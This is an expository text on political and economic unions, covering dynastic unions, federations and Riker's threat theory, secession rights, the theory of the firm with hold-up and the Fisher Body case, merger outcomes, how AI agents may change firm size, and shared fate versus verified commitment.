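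Austria and Hungary tried to manage their differences by renegotiating. They had shared Habsburg rulers for more than three centuries. In 1867, a year after Prussia defeated Austria, Emperor Franz Joseph agreed that Hungary would have its own parliament and government. Common ministers ran foreign affairs, the army and the budget for both countries. Every ten years, the two countries renegotiated the customs union and each one's share of the common costs.

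Renewal let Austria and Hungary adjust the terms as the economy changed. Hungary's share of the common costs rose from 30 percent to 36.4 percent by 1907, when it had about 42 percent of the population. But renewal also gave each side a regular opportunity to threaten the other. In 1897 a dispute over whether officials in the Czech lands must know both Czech and German paralysed the Austrian parliament. It could not pass the renewal, so the two governments relied on temporary measures for years.

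Still, the union survived all of these crises. Hungary left in October 1918, when Austria-Hungary was losing the First World War and its other nationalities were also declaring independence. Historians disagree about whether the union's constitution had already doomed it or it would have lasted without the war.

### What made the difference

The table summarizes the seven unions.

| Union | Shared monarch from | Main common institutions | Outcome |
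|---|---|---|---|
| England and Scotland | 1603 | One parliament from 1707 | Became one state by treaty |
| Poland and Lithuania | 1386, with gaps | One parliament from 1569 | Neighbours divided it up by 1795 |
| Castile and Aragon | 1479, with a gap | Inquisition and royal councils | King imposed one state, 1707–1716 |
| Spain and Portugal | 1580 | Very few | Portugal rebelled in 1640 |
| Britain and Hanover | 1714 | Almost none | Different heirs in 1837 |
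| Sweden and Norway | 1814 | Foreign ministry | Norway left in 1905 |
| Austria and Hungary | 1526 | Army and foreign ministry from 1867 | Collapsed in 1918 |

Succession rules fully explain only the Hanoverian case. They explain the timing of the British and Polish–Lithuanian mergers, because the prospect of losing a common monarch forced both pairs of countries to choose between a closer union and none. But they don't explain why Norway and Portugal left their unions, since the succession in both was clear.

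Both unions that merged their parliaments by agreement lasted, but common institutions may not deserve all the credit, because countries that already want to stay together are more likely to merge their parliaments. Ireland joined the British Parliament in 1801, with 100 seats in the Commons, yet most of it left in 1922. Catholics, who made up most of Ireland's population, had expected the right to sit in Parliament soon after the union, but George III refused and they did not get it until 1829. Common institutions can also cause disputes, as the shared foreign ministry did in Norway.

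A single parliament makes it harder to leave a union. Norway's parliament could declare its union with Sweden over in a single vote. The Scots who wanted to leave in 1713 had to persuade a House of Lords in which Scottish peers held 16 seats. The Irish members who wanted independence had to leave Westminster and set up their own parliament, and a war followed.

Unequal burdens predict the outcomes poorly. Castile paid more than Aragon for two centuries and never tried to leave, while Portugal rebelled against an attempt to make contributions more equal. New demands seem to have been more dangerous than old inequalities, particularly when people thought the demands broke a promise. The Portuguese revolt and the Scottish motion of 1713 fit this pattern. Catalonia's revolt also fits, but it failed, so a grievance was not enough without the means to leave.

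Some elites gained from a union, which helps explain why they supported it while others in the same country opposed it. Portuguese nobles with careers in Madrid tended to stay loyal, while many nobles at home rebelled. Scottish investors and Lithuania's lesser nobles also had more to gain from union than most of their compatriots. Few Scots could vote in 1707, so winning over a small elite may have been enough. It would not have been enough in Norway in 1905, when nearly all adult men could vote.

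Guarantees to the weaker party are harder to judge. On paper, Portugal's were at least as strong as Scotland's. Portugal also kept its own government, which could carry on without Madrid. This protected the Portuguese if the king broke his word, but it also made it easier for them to leave. Scotland gave up most of that protection in 1707 and had to trust the English majority to keep its promises. A weaker country that wanted both a permanent union and a reliable way to enforce its terms had no obvious way to get both.

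## Federations and outside military threat

Scotland gave up its parliament in 1707 in return for promises that it could not enforce. A *federation* reduces this danger by keeping the members' governments and adding a central one. A constitution gives each level the final say on some matters, and neither level can lawfully abolish the other. The members also have a protected part in central decisions. In the United States, for instance, every state elects two senators. *Comparative Federalism* (Burgess, 2006) treats this protected part as the main purpose of a federation.

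An *alliance* is only a promise by separate states to help one another in war. In a *confederation*, the states set up a common institution that has to work through their governments. It can ask them for money and soldiers but usually cannot tax or recruit anyone itself.

### Riker's bargain

The American political scientist William Riker argued in a 1964 book that military threat or ambition lies behind every federation. Many historians had treated each federation as unique. Volden (2004), in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, credits Riker with looking for general claims that others could test.

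Riker assumed that politicians make bargains rationally. A larger country can collect more taxes and raise bigger armies, so some leaders want to expand. If they cannot conquer their neighbours, or would rather not, they can offer a federation instead. The neighbours' leaders would lose some independence by accepting, so they need a strong reason. Riker thought they accept either for protection from a military or diplomatic threat, or for a share in what the larger state might conquer.

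Riker concluded that a federation forms only if one side wants to expand peacefully and the other has a military or diplomatic reason to accept. According to Burgess, Riker checked this against 18 existing federations and nine that had failed. The political scientist Antony Birch objected that leaders may also federate against threats from inside their countries, and Riker later agreed.

Suppose a province's leaders value full control of it at 100 and have a 30 percent chance of losing it to an invader. Independence is then worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 to them. A federation would take a fifth of their powers but cut the risk to 5 percent, so joining is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76. If the risk without the federation were only 10 percent, independence would be worth 90 and they would refuse to join.

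Riker claims that a threat or the hope of conquest is necessary for a federation to form. A federation that formed without either would refute this claim, but a threat that produced no federation would not.

### America, Switzerland and Germany

In 1787 the United States was a confederation whose Congress could not levy taxes. Britain occupied forts on American soil near the Great Lakes, Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American ships, and indebted farmers in Massachusetts had just taken up arms against the state. Burgess notes that the first nine *Federalist Papers*, essays in support of the new constitution, deal mainly with foreign affairs, defence and internal security. But the essays were campaign literature, so they show which arguments their writers expected to persuade readers.

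Riker conceded that economic concerns also played a part, and the convention that wrote the constitution grew out of an earlier meeting about trade. The military danger had been much greater during the War of Independence, when the states agreed only to a confederation. By 1787 they had seen for several years that a confederation could not reliably pay for an army, and that experience probably mattered as much as the threat.

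In Switzerland the threat was partly internal. Seven conservative Catholic cantons (member states) had formed a separate league, and the liberal cantons defeated them in a short civil war in 1847. The winners introduced a federal constitution in 1848. Burgess grants that this fits Riker's military condition, but points out that the old confederation had survived four earlier religious wars without becoming a federation. By then manufacturers also wanted to sell freely across canton borders, and democratic ideas had spread. Because most of the defeated cantons voted against the constitution and had to join anyway, the union was not really a bargain.

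Germany fits Riker's theory better. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, annexed several of Austria's allies, and formed a federation with the remaining northern states. Bavaria and the other southern states made military alliances with Prussia but stayed out of the federation. They agreed to join in November 1870, while fighting France on Prussia's side. The Prussian leader, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to expand and offered Bavaria generous terms, including its own railways, its own postal service and command of its army in peacetime. He also secretly paid Bavaria's king, who was short of money. But France had lost its main armies by the time the southern states agreed to join, so they had at least as much reason to worry about their position beside a powerful Prussia as about a French invasion.

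### Is a threat necessary?

If fear of a fellow member counts as a threat, it is hard to find a federation without one. Burgess recounts that the political theorists S. Rufus Davis and Preston King both made this objection. Davis considered it a truism that states unite partly for security. King added that a historian can emphasize the danger where a federation formed and downplay it where one failed.

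Riker's account of Nigeria, which became a federation in 1954, supports King's complaint. Riker named the ambitions of Ghana and its leader, Kwame Nkrumah, as the main outside threat. *The origins of Nigerian federalism* (2013) argues that this threat cannot explain the federation, given the other forces pulling Nigeria together and apart. Ghana was also much smaller than Nigeria and was still a British colony in 1954.

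Canada is a less clear case. It federated in 1867, soon after the American Civil War, and Riker took the United States to be the threat. Burgess replies that federation did almost nothing for local defence. Much of the pressure to federate came from politicians in what is now Ontario, who wanted to escape a deadlocked legislature they shared with what is now Quebec.

Economic dependence, as well as the military threat that Riker emphasized, may lead states to federate. Rector (2009), in *Federations*, argues that states federate when they want to cooperate but a treaty would leave some of them open to extortion. Suppose one state builds its railways and factories around a neighbour's port. The neighbour can then demand money by threatening to close the port, which is a version of the commitment problem. The first state may therefore refuse a customs union and insist on a federal constitution,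 which would make leaving damaging for the neighbour too.

Rector compares Australia, whose colonies federated in 1901, with New Zealand, which took part in early talks but stayed out. New Zealand sold most of its exports to Britain and so depended little on the Australian colonies. This fits the theory, but the more than 1,000 miles of sea between them also gave New Zealanders a reason to govern themselves.

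### Why most threats lead only to alliances

States under threat usually sign an alliance and keep their independence. *Alliances Versus Federations* (1994) uses game theory to work out when they would federate instead. Nobody enforces an alliance, so it lasts only while each member gains by keeping to it, whereas a federation has a central authority that can compel its members. In the model, states federate only if no stable alliance would serve them well enough and if what they gain outweighs the sovereignty they lose.

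In the earlier example, an alliance that cut the risk of invasion to 5 percent without taking any powers from the province would be worth 95 to it, far more than the 76 from federating. But if the allies might desert, leaving the risk at 25 percent, the alliance would be worth only 75, slightly less than federating.

Joseph Parent, a political scientist, proposed a narrower version of the threat theory. Schwartz's *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* quotes his claim that states unite voluntarily when a threat is "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". The last two conditions make sense, because a threat that will soon pass calls only for an alliance, and one that endangers a single partner gives the others little reason to give up their independence. The first is harder to apply, because it is difficult to judge whether a threat was optimally intense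 without knowing whether a union followed.

Even when states do unite, a threat doesn't determine whether they form a federation. In *Structuring the State* (2006), Daniel Ziblatt compares Germany with Italy, which unified at about the same time. Prussia negotiated a federation with the other German states, while Piedmont absorbed the other Italian states, even though Prussia was stronger relative to its neighbours. Ziblatt argues that most German states had working parliaments and administrations, which could go on collecting taxes and keeping order after they joined. Most of the Italian states could not do this, and several collapsed during unification, so Piedmont governed them directly.

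Ziblatt's comparison doesn't contradict Riker's theory, since Italy never became a federation, but it adds the condition that members must be able to carry out their side of the federal bargain. Bednar, reviewing Ziblatt's book, recommends it to anyone who proposes federalism for a country in transition.

### European defence as a test

Riker predicted in 1975 that the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, would not become a federation unless a significant threat appeared. Wikisum's *Riker*, an anonymous set of student notes, calls this "flat wrong" because the EU became more centralized after the Soviet threat ended.

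Whether the prediction was wrong depends on what counts as a federation. Riker's definition requires only that each level of government make final decisions on some activities. The European Central Bank sets interest rates for every country that uses the euro, so the EU arguably qualifies already. But the EU has no army and cannot tax citizens directly. If a federation must have those powers, the prediction has held.

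Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much better test of whether outside military threats lead to federation than anything in the previous thirty years. In *Has Riker Found His Way Back to Brussels?*, Fabbrini finds that the invasion did not push the EU toward federation, because European countries already had NATO. The alliance was ready for immediate use, though it left them dependent on the United States, which is far from the danger.

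Genschel also found very little growth in the EU's own military and fiscal powers after the invasion. Instead, EU institutions helped national governments strengthen theirs. In 2025, for example, the EU agreed to borrow up to €150 billion and lend it to governments for defence. Genschel argues that a military threat can block centralization as well as encourage it. One plausible reason is that a government that needs weapons this year will turn to the army and ministry it already has.

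If NATO kept Europe from federating, doubts about American protection should make federation more attractive. Duff's *A federal defence union for Ukraine* makes this case in response to President Trump's reduced commitment to Europe. Oxford Political Review's *Europe's Defence Awakening* (2026) also calls for federal integration, though it acknowledges that the shocks of 2014, 2016 and 2022 did not produce unified action. It describes 2025 as the turning point.

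Other specialists want Europe to defend itself without federating. *Making defence European again*, published in June 2026 by the foreign policy think tank ECFR, argues that Europeans do not need a "new institutional superstructure". It proposes using NATO's command structure for military operations, the EU for funding, and small groups of countries for quick action.

None of this refutes Riker's theory, which does not imply that every threat produces a federation. However, the European case suggests that threat alone is a poor predictor of federation. Parent's condition that the threat be symmetrical may help explain why, since Estonia has much more to fear from Russia than Portugal does.

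### What holds a federation together

The military threat that led to a federation may disappear. If nobody threatened the province in the earlier example, independence would be worth 100 to its leaders and membership only 80, so they would want to leave unless leaving had serious drawbacks or the federation had brought them other benefits.

Riker thought that political parties largely determine how a federation develops. If one disciplined party governs both the centre and the regions, the constitutional division of powers has little effect. His examples included the Soviet Union and Mexico during its long period of one-party rule.

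*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 2005) gives a more general account. It starts from a problem Riker raised. The centre must be strong enough to provide common goods such as defence and make the members contribute, but not so strong that it can take over their powers. Because nobody outside the federation will enforce the constitution, it lasts only if the centre and the members each do better by respecting it, which is what de Figueiredo and Weingast mean by "self-enforcing".

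A strong centre can punish a member that refuses to pay its share. Members have more difficulty restraining the centre, because they usually have to act together. Suppose a federation has three members, and each year the centre picks one at random and illegally takes 6 from it. Each member loses 2 a year on average. If all three withhold their taxes in protest, each loses 1 and the seizures stop. But a member that protests alone loses 1 and changes nothing, so each will protest only if it expects the others to join in.

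A written constitution can help the members of a federation resist the centre together, even if no court can enforce it, because they can agree in advance on which acts they will all oppose. It helps less if they interpret it differently. It also fails if the centre always takes from the same member and shares the proceeds with the others, who then have no reason to object.

Voting rules can make resistance easier. In the German Empire of 1871, 14 of the 58 votes in the federal council could block a constitutional amendment. Prussia had 17 votes, so it could block one alone. Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg had 14 between them, so they could block one by voting together.

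### Unions that broke up

Riker expected federations to break up only when they faced no significant threat. The table compares this prediction with six departures, including two from unions that were not federations.

| Who left | Outside threat at the time | Written right to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven American states, 1860–61 | Little | No | The other states defeated them in a war |
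| Syria, from the United Arab Republic, 1961 | Israel | No | Egypt let it go after a coup |
| Jamaica, from the West Indies Federation, 1961–62 | Little | No | The federation dissolved |
| Singapore, from Malaysia, 1965 | Indonesia | No | Malaysia expelled it |
| The Soviet republics, 1990–91 | Fading | Yes | The union dissolved after some violence |
| Britain, from the EU, 2020 | Russia, but less urgent than in 2022 | Yes | It left under a negotiated agreement |

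Syria and Egypt merged in 1958 under Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Schwartz presents this as a case that Parent missed, and explains it by domestic politics rather than an outside threat. Syrian officers and politicians who feared domestic rivals, particularly the communists, had asked Nasser for a union. He insisted on a single state instead of a federation and made Syria dissolve its political parties. Egyptians took many of the top posts, and in July 1961 Nasser nationalized large companies. Syria had given up its government but still had most of its army, and that September some of its officers seized Damascus and declared independence. The two countries had no common border, and Nasser soon gave up the idea of resisting by force.

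Ten British Caribbean territories formed the West Indies Federation in 1958. Riker thought its founders had wasted their effort, because they had no military reason to unite. The federal government could not tax incomes for its first five years and relied mainly on payments from its members. Jamaica had more than half the population but only 17 of the 45 seats in the lower house, and many Jamaicans feared that a stronger federal government would make them support the poorer islands. In a 1961 referendum, 54 percent of Jamaican voters chose to leave. Trinidad and Tobago then left too, because it would have had to pay most of the cost, and Britain dissolved the federation in 1962.

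Singapore is harder for Riker to explain. It joined Malaysia in 1963, when Indonesia was already trying to break up the new federation, first with raids and later with bombs. One bomb killed three people in Singapore in March 1965. Malaysia expelled Singapore that August, while the conflict continued. The two governments had quarrelled over taxes, a promised common market and special rights for Malays, and riots between Malays and Chinese had killed dozens of people. Riker listed Singapore's membership among the attempts that lacked the necessary conditions, yet the threat was real. British troops were defending both places and could continue to do so after they separated, which made a federation less necessary, as NATO did in Europe.

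### Secession and the right to leave

The American Constitution contains no rule about states leaving the Union. Until 1850 the country had as many slave states as free ones, so either side could block laws in the Senate, and slaveholders did not have to rely on northern promises. By 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency that year without carrying any slave states, and eleven of them then seceded.

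In March 1861, after the first seven Southern states had seceded, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have protected slavery forever in the states where it existed, but none of the seven came back. Slaveholders had little reason to trust a promise from a majority that was likely to keep growing. They also wanted slavery to spread to new territories, which the amendment did not offer. More than 600,000 people died in the war that followed. In 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states.

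The Soviet constitution, by contrast, gave every republic the right to secede freely. For decades the republics couldn't use this right in practice, because the Communist Party controlled them all and would have punished anyone who tried. When Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, the Soviet government cut off most of its fuel and passed a law that required a two-thirds referendum vote and a transition of up to five years for secession. In January 1991, Soviet troops killed more than a dozen people in Lithuania's capital.

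Then a coup by Communist hardliners failed that August, the party lost power, and the union had dissolved by the end of the year. The written right to secede had not protected Lithuania, but each republic already had its own borders, parliament and legal claim to independence, which made leaving much easier once the central government was too weak to stop it.

Since 2009 the EU treaties have included a procedure for leaving. A country gives notice, and its membership ends after two years unless it reaches an agreement sooner or all the governments agree to an extension. Britain voted to leave in 2016, gave notice in 2017 and left in January 2020. The deadline put more pressure on Britain than on the EU, because Britain would have suffered more if talks had failed. Nobody used force, but the written procedure was not the only reason, since the EU has no army.

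A right to leave makes a union safer to join and gives the centre a reason to treat its members well. It also gives every member a threat to use in ordinary disputes, as the ten-year renewals did in Austria-Hungary. Canada's Supreme Court sought a compromise in 1998, three years after Quebec voted to stay by about one percentage point. It ruled that Quebec could not leave unilaterally, but that the rest of Canada would have to negotiate if a clear majority voted for secession on a clear question. The judges left politicians to decide what counts as clear. By de Figueiredo and Weingast's reasoning, that is a weakness, because the two sides could disagree about whether a vote had met the conditions at the moment when a shared answer mattered most.

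## Firms: what a merger solves and what it cannot

Courts can usually enforce agreements between companies, an advantage that members of a federation often lack. Companies could therefore cooperate by contract and stay separate, yet many merge. To explain why, economists first had to explain why companies exist at all.

### Coase's question

Early 20th-century economists described an economy directed almost entirely by prices. If steel was worth more to shipbuilders than to carmakers, the shipbuilders paid more and got the steel. Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that this doesn't describe the inside of a company. A worker usually changes departments because a manager orders it, not because the other department pays more. This raises the question of why companies need managers if prices coordinate people so well.

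Coase answered that using the market involves transaction costs, such as the work of finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange. An employer needs only one contract with each worker, who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer doesn't yet know what work will be needed. A hospital manager, for instance, can't predict in January which patients the nurses will treat in June.

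Coase thought that one giant firm doesn't produce everything, despite the savings firms make, because management becomes less efficient as a firm grows. In his view, each extra transaction costs more to organize, and managers make more mistakes about where to use resources. A firm should therefore grow until handling one more transaction itself would cost as much as using the market.

By itself, this theory can explain almost any merger after the fact, since someone can always claim that the market would have cost more. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), describes the search for a way to predict which transactions firms bring in-house. The most useful predictor was how specialized the investments are.

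### Hold-up and ownership

Suppose a supplier spends $10 million on machines that can make parts for only one carmaker. When the carmaker changes a design or the contract runs out, it can demand a lower price. The supplier will accept any price that covers its running costs, because the machines are worth little elsewhere. Using another party's dependence to get better terms, as the neighbour who threatens to close a port does, is called *hold-up*. A supplier that expects it may never buy the machines.

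Williamson therefore predicted that firms would buy standard goods on the market but tend to own the suppliers of specialized ones. By 2006 researchers had run more than 800 tests of the wider theory, and Williamson reports that the results broadly supported it.

Grossman and Hart (1986) argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that a merger does not necessarily end hold-up, because the supplier's owner becomes an employee who is just as self-interested as before. They were objecting to the view that a merger ends hold-up because a firm has no reason to exploit itself.

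Suppose A and B run businesses that work together, and each can make an investment that raises their joint earnings. A's investment costs 6 and adds 10, while B's costs 2 and adds 5, so making both would produce a surplus of 4 + 3 = 7. But A and B can't write the investments into a contract, perhaps because the investments are mostly effort that no court could measure. They divide the earnings only after each has paid for its own investment.

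If A and B stay separate and split the earnings equally, A would spend 6 to get 5, so A doesn't invest. B would spend 2 to get 2.5, so B does. If A buys B's business and keeps all the earnings, A invests, but B, who now works for A, has no reason to.

| Ownership | A's return for spending 6 | B's return for spending 2 | Who invests | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 5 | 2.5 | B | 3 |
| A owns both | 10 | 0 | A | 4 |
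| B owns both | 0 | 5 | B | 3 |
| Ideal | – | – | Both | 7 |

A and B would both gain if A bought B's business at any price between 0.5 and 1.5, but they would still be 3 short of the ideal. A merger can also reduce the surplus. If A's investment cost 4 instead of 6, both parties would invest while separate and the surplus would be 9. If A then bought B's business, the surplus would be only 6.

A change of ownership strengthens one party's incentives and weakens the other's, and in general no division of ownership gives both parties the right incentives. This is the central result of property-rights theory, which Grossman and Hart introduced and Hart and John Moore extended in 1990. The theory treats ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. If a publisher's contract with a printer doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print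 one.

The example exaggerates how much an owner gets. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides still bargain after a purchase and split the gains from agreement equally. The buyer ends up with more because it now does better if the talks fail. The seller has lost that fallback, so it has less reason to invest.

The best arrangement depends on how much each side cares about how each business is run. The two should stay separate if each side cares mainly about its own business, but one side should own both if it cares a great deal about how both are run and the other hardly cares at all.

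### The puzzle of selective intervention

A and B could seemingly get the full 7 if A bought B's business and promised B half of whatever B's investment adds. A would keep all the earnings from its own investment, B would get 2.5 for spending 2, and both would invest. More generally, a firm could buy its supplier, let the manager run it as before, and step in only when doing so raised the total. Williamson calls this policy *selective intervention*. The merged firm would never do worse than two separate firms and would sometimes do better, so by the same reasoning it should keep buying firms until it owned everything. The puzzle is why real firms can't practise selective intervention.

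The main answer is that neither side can rely on the other's promises. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) explains that the buyer controls the accounts after a merger. A can lower the price it pays for B's parts, or charge B's division for more of the head office's costs, until B's profit disappears. Before the merger, B could have refused and taken the machines elsewhere, but now they belong to A. A manager at B whose pay depends on this year's profit is also tempted to run the machines hard and skip the maintenance, because A will have to replace them.

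Courts will hear a dispute over prices between two firms, but they generally refuse to hear the same dispute between two divisions of one firm, so A and B lose their outside enforcer when they merge. B is then in much the same position as Scotland after 1707, because its guarantees depend on A's good will. A also cannot sign away its power to interfere, because ownership covers exactly those decisions that nobody could list in advance.

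Firms often deal with this by paying managers a salary instead of a share of the profit. The two sides then have less to quarrel about, but managers have less reason to cut costs or try new ideas. Williamson quotes a newspaper report that Eastman Kodak paid its employees $3.6 million in 1983 for suggestions that the company thought had saved $16 million. An independent supplier with the same ideas might have kept much more of the savings.

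Managers in a merged firm can move money and jobs between divisions, so employees also spend time lobbying them. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called the resulting waste "influence costs", which include bad decisions as well as lost time. Separate firms have less of this problem because no manager can move money from one to the other.

Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, tried to give its staff some of the freedom of independent firms. In the early 1990s it let them choose their own projects and largely abolished formal ranks. In *More on Selective Intervention*, the management scholar Nicolai Foss cites a study that found that managers' interventions made this experiment hard to sustain. The company later returned to a more conventional structure. *More on Selective Intervention* suggests that unions, concern for reputation and distance from top managers can all limit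 interference. But managers who hold back must also give up some useful interventions, so the merged firm still falls short of the ideal.

### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

The standard example of hold-up is Fisher Body, a car-body maker run by six brothers. In 1919 General Motors (GM) bought 60 percent of Fisher's shares and agreed to buy its closed bodies, the kind with a fixed roof, from Fisher for ten years at cost plus 17.6 percent. GM bought the remaining shares in 1926.

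The economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that GM did this to escape hold-up. Demand for closed cars had grown much faster than anyone expected, and GM had to buy from Fisher. According to their account and Klein's later versions, Fisher hired extra workers instead of buying machines, because it could charge GM $117.60 for every $100 it paid in wages. It also put its plants far from GM's and charged GM for the transport. Economists repeated the story for more than twenty years.

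In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) found that nearly all the body plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 stood close to GM factories, and that GM had paid for at least one of them. By 1924 three of the Fisher brothers sat on GM's board, which makes it unlikely that they were cheating the company. Coase had doubted the importance of hold-up since 1932, after visiting A. O. Smith, a firm that used specialized equipment to make car frames, mostly for GM. The two companies worked together under contract for decades without merging.

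Klein's *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000) accepted that the contract worked well until 1924 but maintained that it then broke down. GM wanted a new body plant beside its factories in Flint, Michigan, and Fisher refused to build one. Coase attributes the refusal partly to Fisher's other customers, whom Fisher could supply more cheaply from Detroit. Klein's *Asset Specificity and Holdups* (2009) added that a firm can hold up its partner just by threatening to put plants in the wrong place. That is true in principle, but it makes the holdup claim harder to test, because well-placed plants no longer count against it.

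*Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) found a much clearer hold-up eight years after the merger. The brothers had lost their fortunes in the Depression, and in March 1934 they threatened to leave GM together unless it helped them recover. They had deliberately kept the running of the body division to themselves, and most outside suppliers had disappeared. GM's managers gave in. Company lawyers said the firm could not legally grant the share options the brothers wanted, so senior executives offered them options to buy 100,000 of the executives' own shares at $40 each. Most of the executives at the meeting thought the demand was almost a hold-up.

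Freeland argues that GM bought Fisher largely to keep the brothers' knowledge. GM paid $136 million in its own shares for Fisher shares with a market value of $92.3 million. Klein can read this 47 percent premium as the price of ending a hold-up, so it doesn't settle why GM bought Fisher in 1926. However, the original story about distant plants is wrong, and the best-documented hold-up came from employees. After GM acquired the factories, the brothers could still leave and take their knowledge with them.

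### How mergers turn out

A firm can promise its merger partner equality without intending it. In 1998 the German carmaker Daimler-Benz and the American carmaker Chrysler joined in a share exchange worth about $36 billion, which they called a merger of equals. Two years later Daimler's head, Jürgen Schrempp, told the *Financial Times* that he had always wanted Chrysler to be a division, and that Chrysler's side would have refused the deal if he had said so. Some shareholders sued, and the company paid $300 million to settle one of the cases.

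By then most of Chrysler's senior American managers had left, and Chrysler was losing money. Managers at Mercedes, Daimler's luxury brand, were reluctant to share parts with a cheaper brand, although sharing was one of the main ways to save money. In 2007 Daimler sold 80 percent of Chrysler to an investment firm for $7.4 billion, most of which went into Chrysler itself. Chrysler also faced strong Japanese competition and high pension and health costs, so the merger wasn't the only cause of its problems. It went bankrupt in 2009.

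Most mergers do better than this, at least in investors' opinion. Economists usually measure the expected gain by how far share prices move when companies announce a deal, after subtracting the movement of the overall market. Gregor Andrade, Mark Mitchell and Erik Stafford measured this for about 3,700 American mergers between 1973 and 1998. Over three days, shares in the company being bought rose by 16 percent on average, while the buyer's fell by 0.7 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The combined value of the two rose by 1.8 percent. Investors thus expected mergers to create some value, nearly all of it for the sellers.

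A few very bad deals can outweigh many good ones. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz found that buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion around the announcements of deals between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. Without 87 of those deals, the buyers would have gained overall. Large deals seem to have improved since. In a study of deals after 2009, George Alexandridis and colleagues found that buyers gained an average of about $62 million when they announced purchases worth at least $500 million.

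Share prices reflect what investors expect, and they can rise because a merger reduces competition rather than because it makes the firm more efficient. Another test is whether the union lasts. Steven Kaplan and Michael Weisbach studied 271 large acquisitions made from 1971 to 1982 and found that buyers had sold almost 44 percent of the acquired companies by the end of 1989. Buyers were nearly four times as likely to sell a company if its business was unrelated to their own. But among the sales they could classify, they judged only a third to a half to be failures. Some buyers had improved a company and sold it at a profit, so a corporate union can succeed without being permanent.

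### Will AI agents make firms smaller?

If AI agents can find suppliers, compare offers and negotiate, they could reduce the costs that Coase thought explained why firms exist. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting much cheaper. They also expect new problems, such as congestion when agents can send offers and enquiries at almost no cost. They say the overall effect on welfare is an empirical question.

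Firms should get smaller when it becomes easier to trade through a market. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell complete AI services for fields such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the whole package because connecting separate tools was difficult. If an agent can connect them, customers will pay mainly for the parts the agent can't easily assemble, and the firms will shrink and focus on those parts.

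*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives reasons to expect larger firms. A firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its others, and it can use data from one part of the business to improve the rest. Agents may also make large organizations easier to coordinate. Firms could then expand into many industries, and a smaller number of them might dominate.

Coase dealt with the same problem in a footnote about the telephone, which made it easier both to buy from other firms and to manage distant offices. The effect on firm size depends on how much each cost falls. Suppose a firm can do a task itself for 8 or buy it for 10. If AI reduces these costs to 6 and 4, the firm will start buying. If it reduces them to 3 and 4, the firm will keep doing the task itself. A large fall in the cost of using markets therefore does not necessarily make firms smaller.

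The effect will probably also differ within a single firm. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that firms will shrink overall but notes that some systems hold so much specialized data that they are expensive to replace. A company that relies on such a system is open to hold-up, however cheaply its agents can negotiate. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that someone has to answer for the result. A company may keep an audit in-house even if it could buy one cheaply from a chain of AI providers, because it will have to defend the audit if something goes wrong.

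In Grossman and Hart's property-rights model, ownership would stop mattering if the parties could write all the important decisions into a contract at the start. A and B could then agree that both will invest, and they would get the full 7 whether they merged or not. Agents that could foresee many more situations, and prove to a court what each side had done, would come closer to writing such a contract, though faster negotiation alone would not make it possible.

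## Shared fate and verified commitment as grounds for union

A union can be based on verified commitment or on shared fate. Two agents that might still want to cheat could rely on each other if they could write every important decision into an enforceable contract. The cells of a young embryo share a fate and need no contract, because they are clones and none of their genes would gain from cheating.

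Parties have a *shared fate* when they can gain or lose only together, which removes their wish to defect, meaning to gain at a partner's expense. Two people in a leaking boat share a fate if neither can swim. A *verified commitment* is a promise that the other party can confirm is binding before relying on it. It lets one party rely on another that may still want to defect. A bank that lends money against a house doesn't share the borrower's fate, but it can check who owns the house, and a court will let it sell the house if the borrower stops paying.

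### A formula for shared fate

Most partners share only part of their fate. In 2005 the biologist Gilbert Roberts proposed a rule for such cases. Let *s* be A's stake in B, meaning how much A values a gain to B compared with an equal gain of its own. A does better by helping B when

*sb* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to B and *c* is the cost to A. If help is worth 5 to B and costs A 3, A should help only if *s* is above 3/5, or 0.6. At a stake of 0.5 A won't help, even though the two together would have been 2 better off. At a stake of 1 A helps whenever doing so raises the total, and if B has the same stake in A, they have nothing to fight over. A stake can also be negative, as when a rival benefits from B's losses.

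Hamilton's rule has the same form, with relatedness in place of stake, and *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) describes Roberts's rule as a generalization of it. Kinship is only one source of a stake. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) defines fitness interdependence as the degree to which organisms affect one another's success in passing on their genes, and compares it to a Ferris wheel. People in the same car rise and fall together, people in nearby cars mostly do, and people in opposite cars move in opposite directions. Among the Maasai of East Africa, for example, some herders form partnerships in which each gives the other livestock in times of need without expecting repayment, which makes both herds more likely to survive.

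A's stake in B may be larger than B's stake in A, and either can change. For instance, someone who plans to leave a group soon has less reason to care how well it does. B therefore needs a way to tell how large A's stake is. Barclay and colleagues propose a model in which A can show this by making sacrifices to help B.

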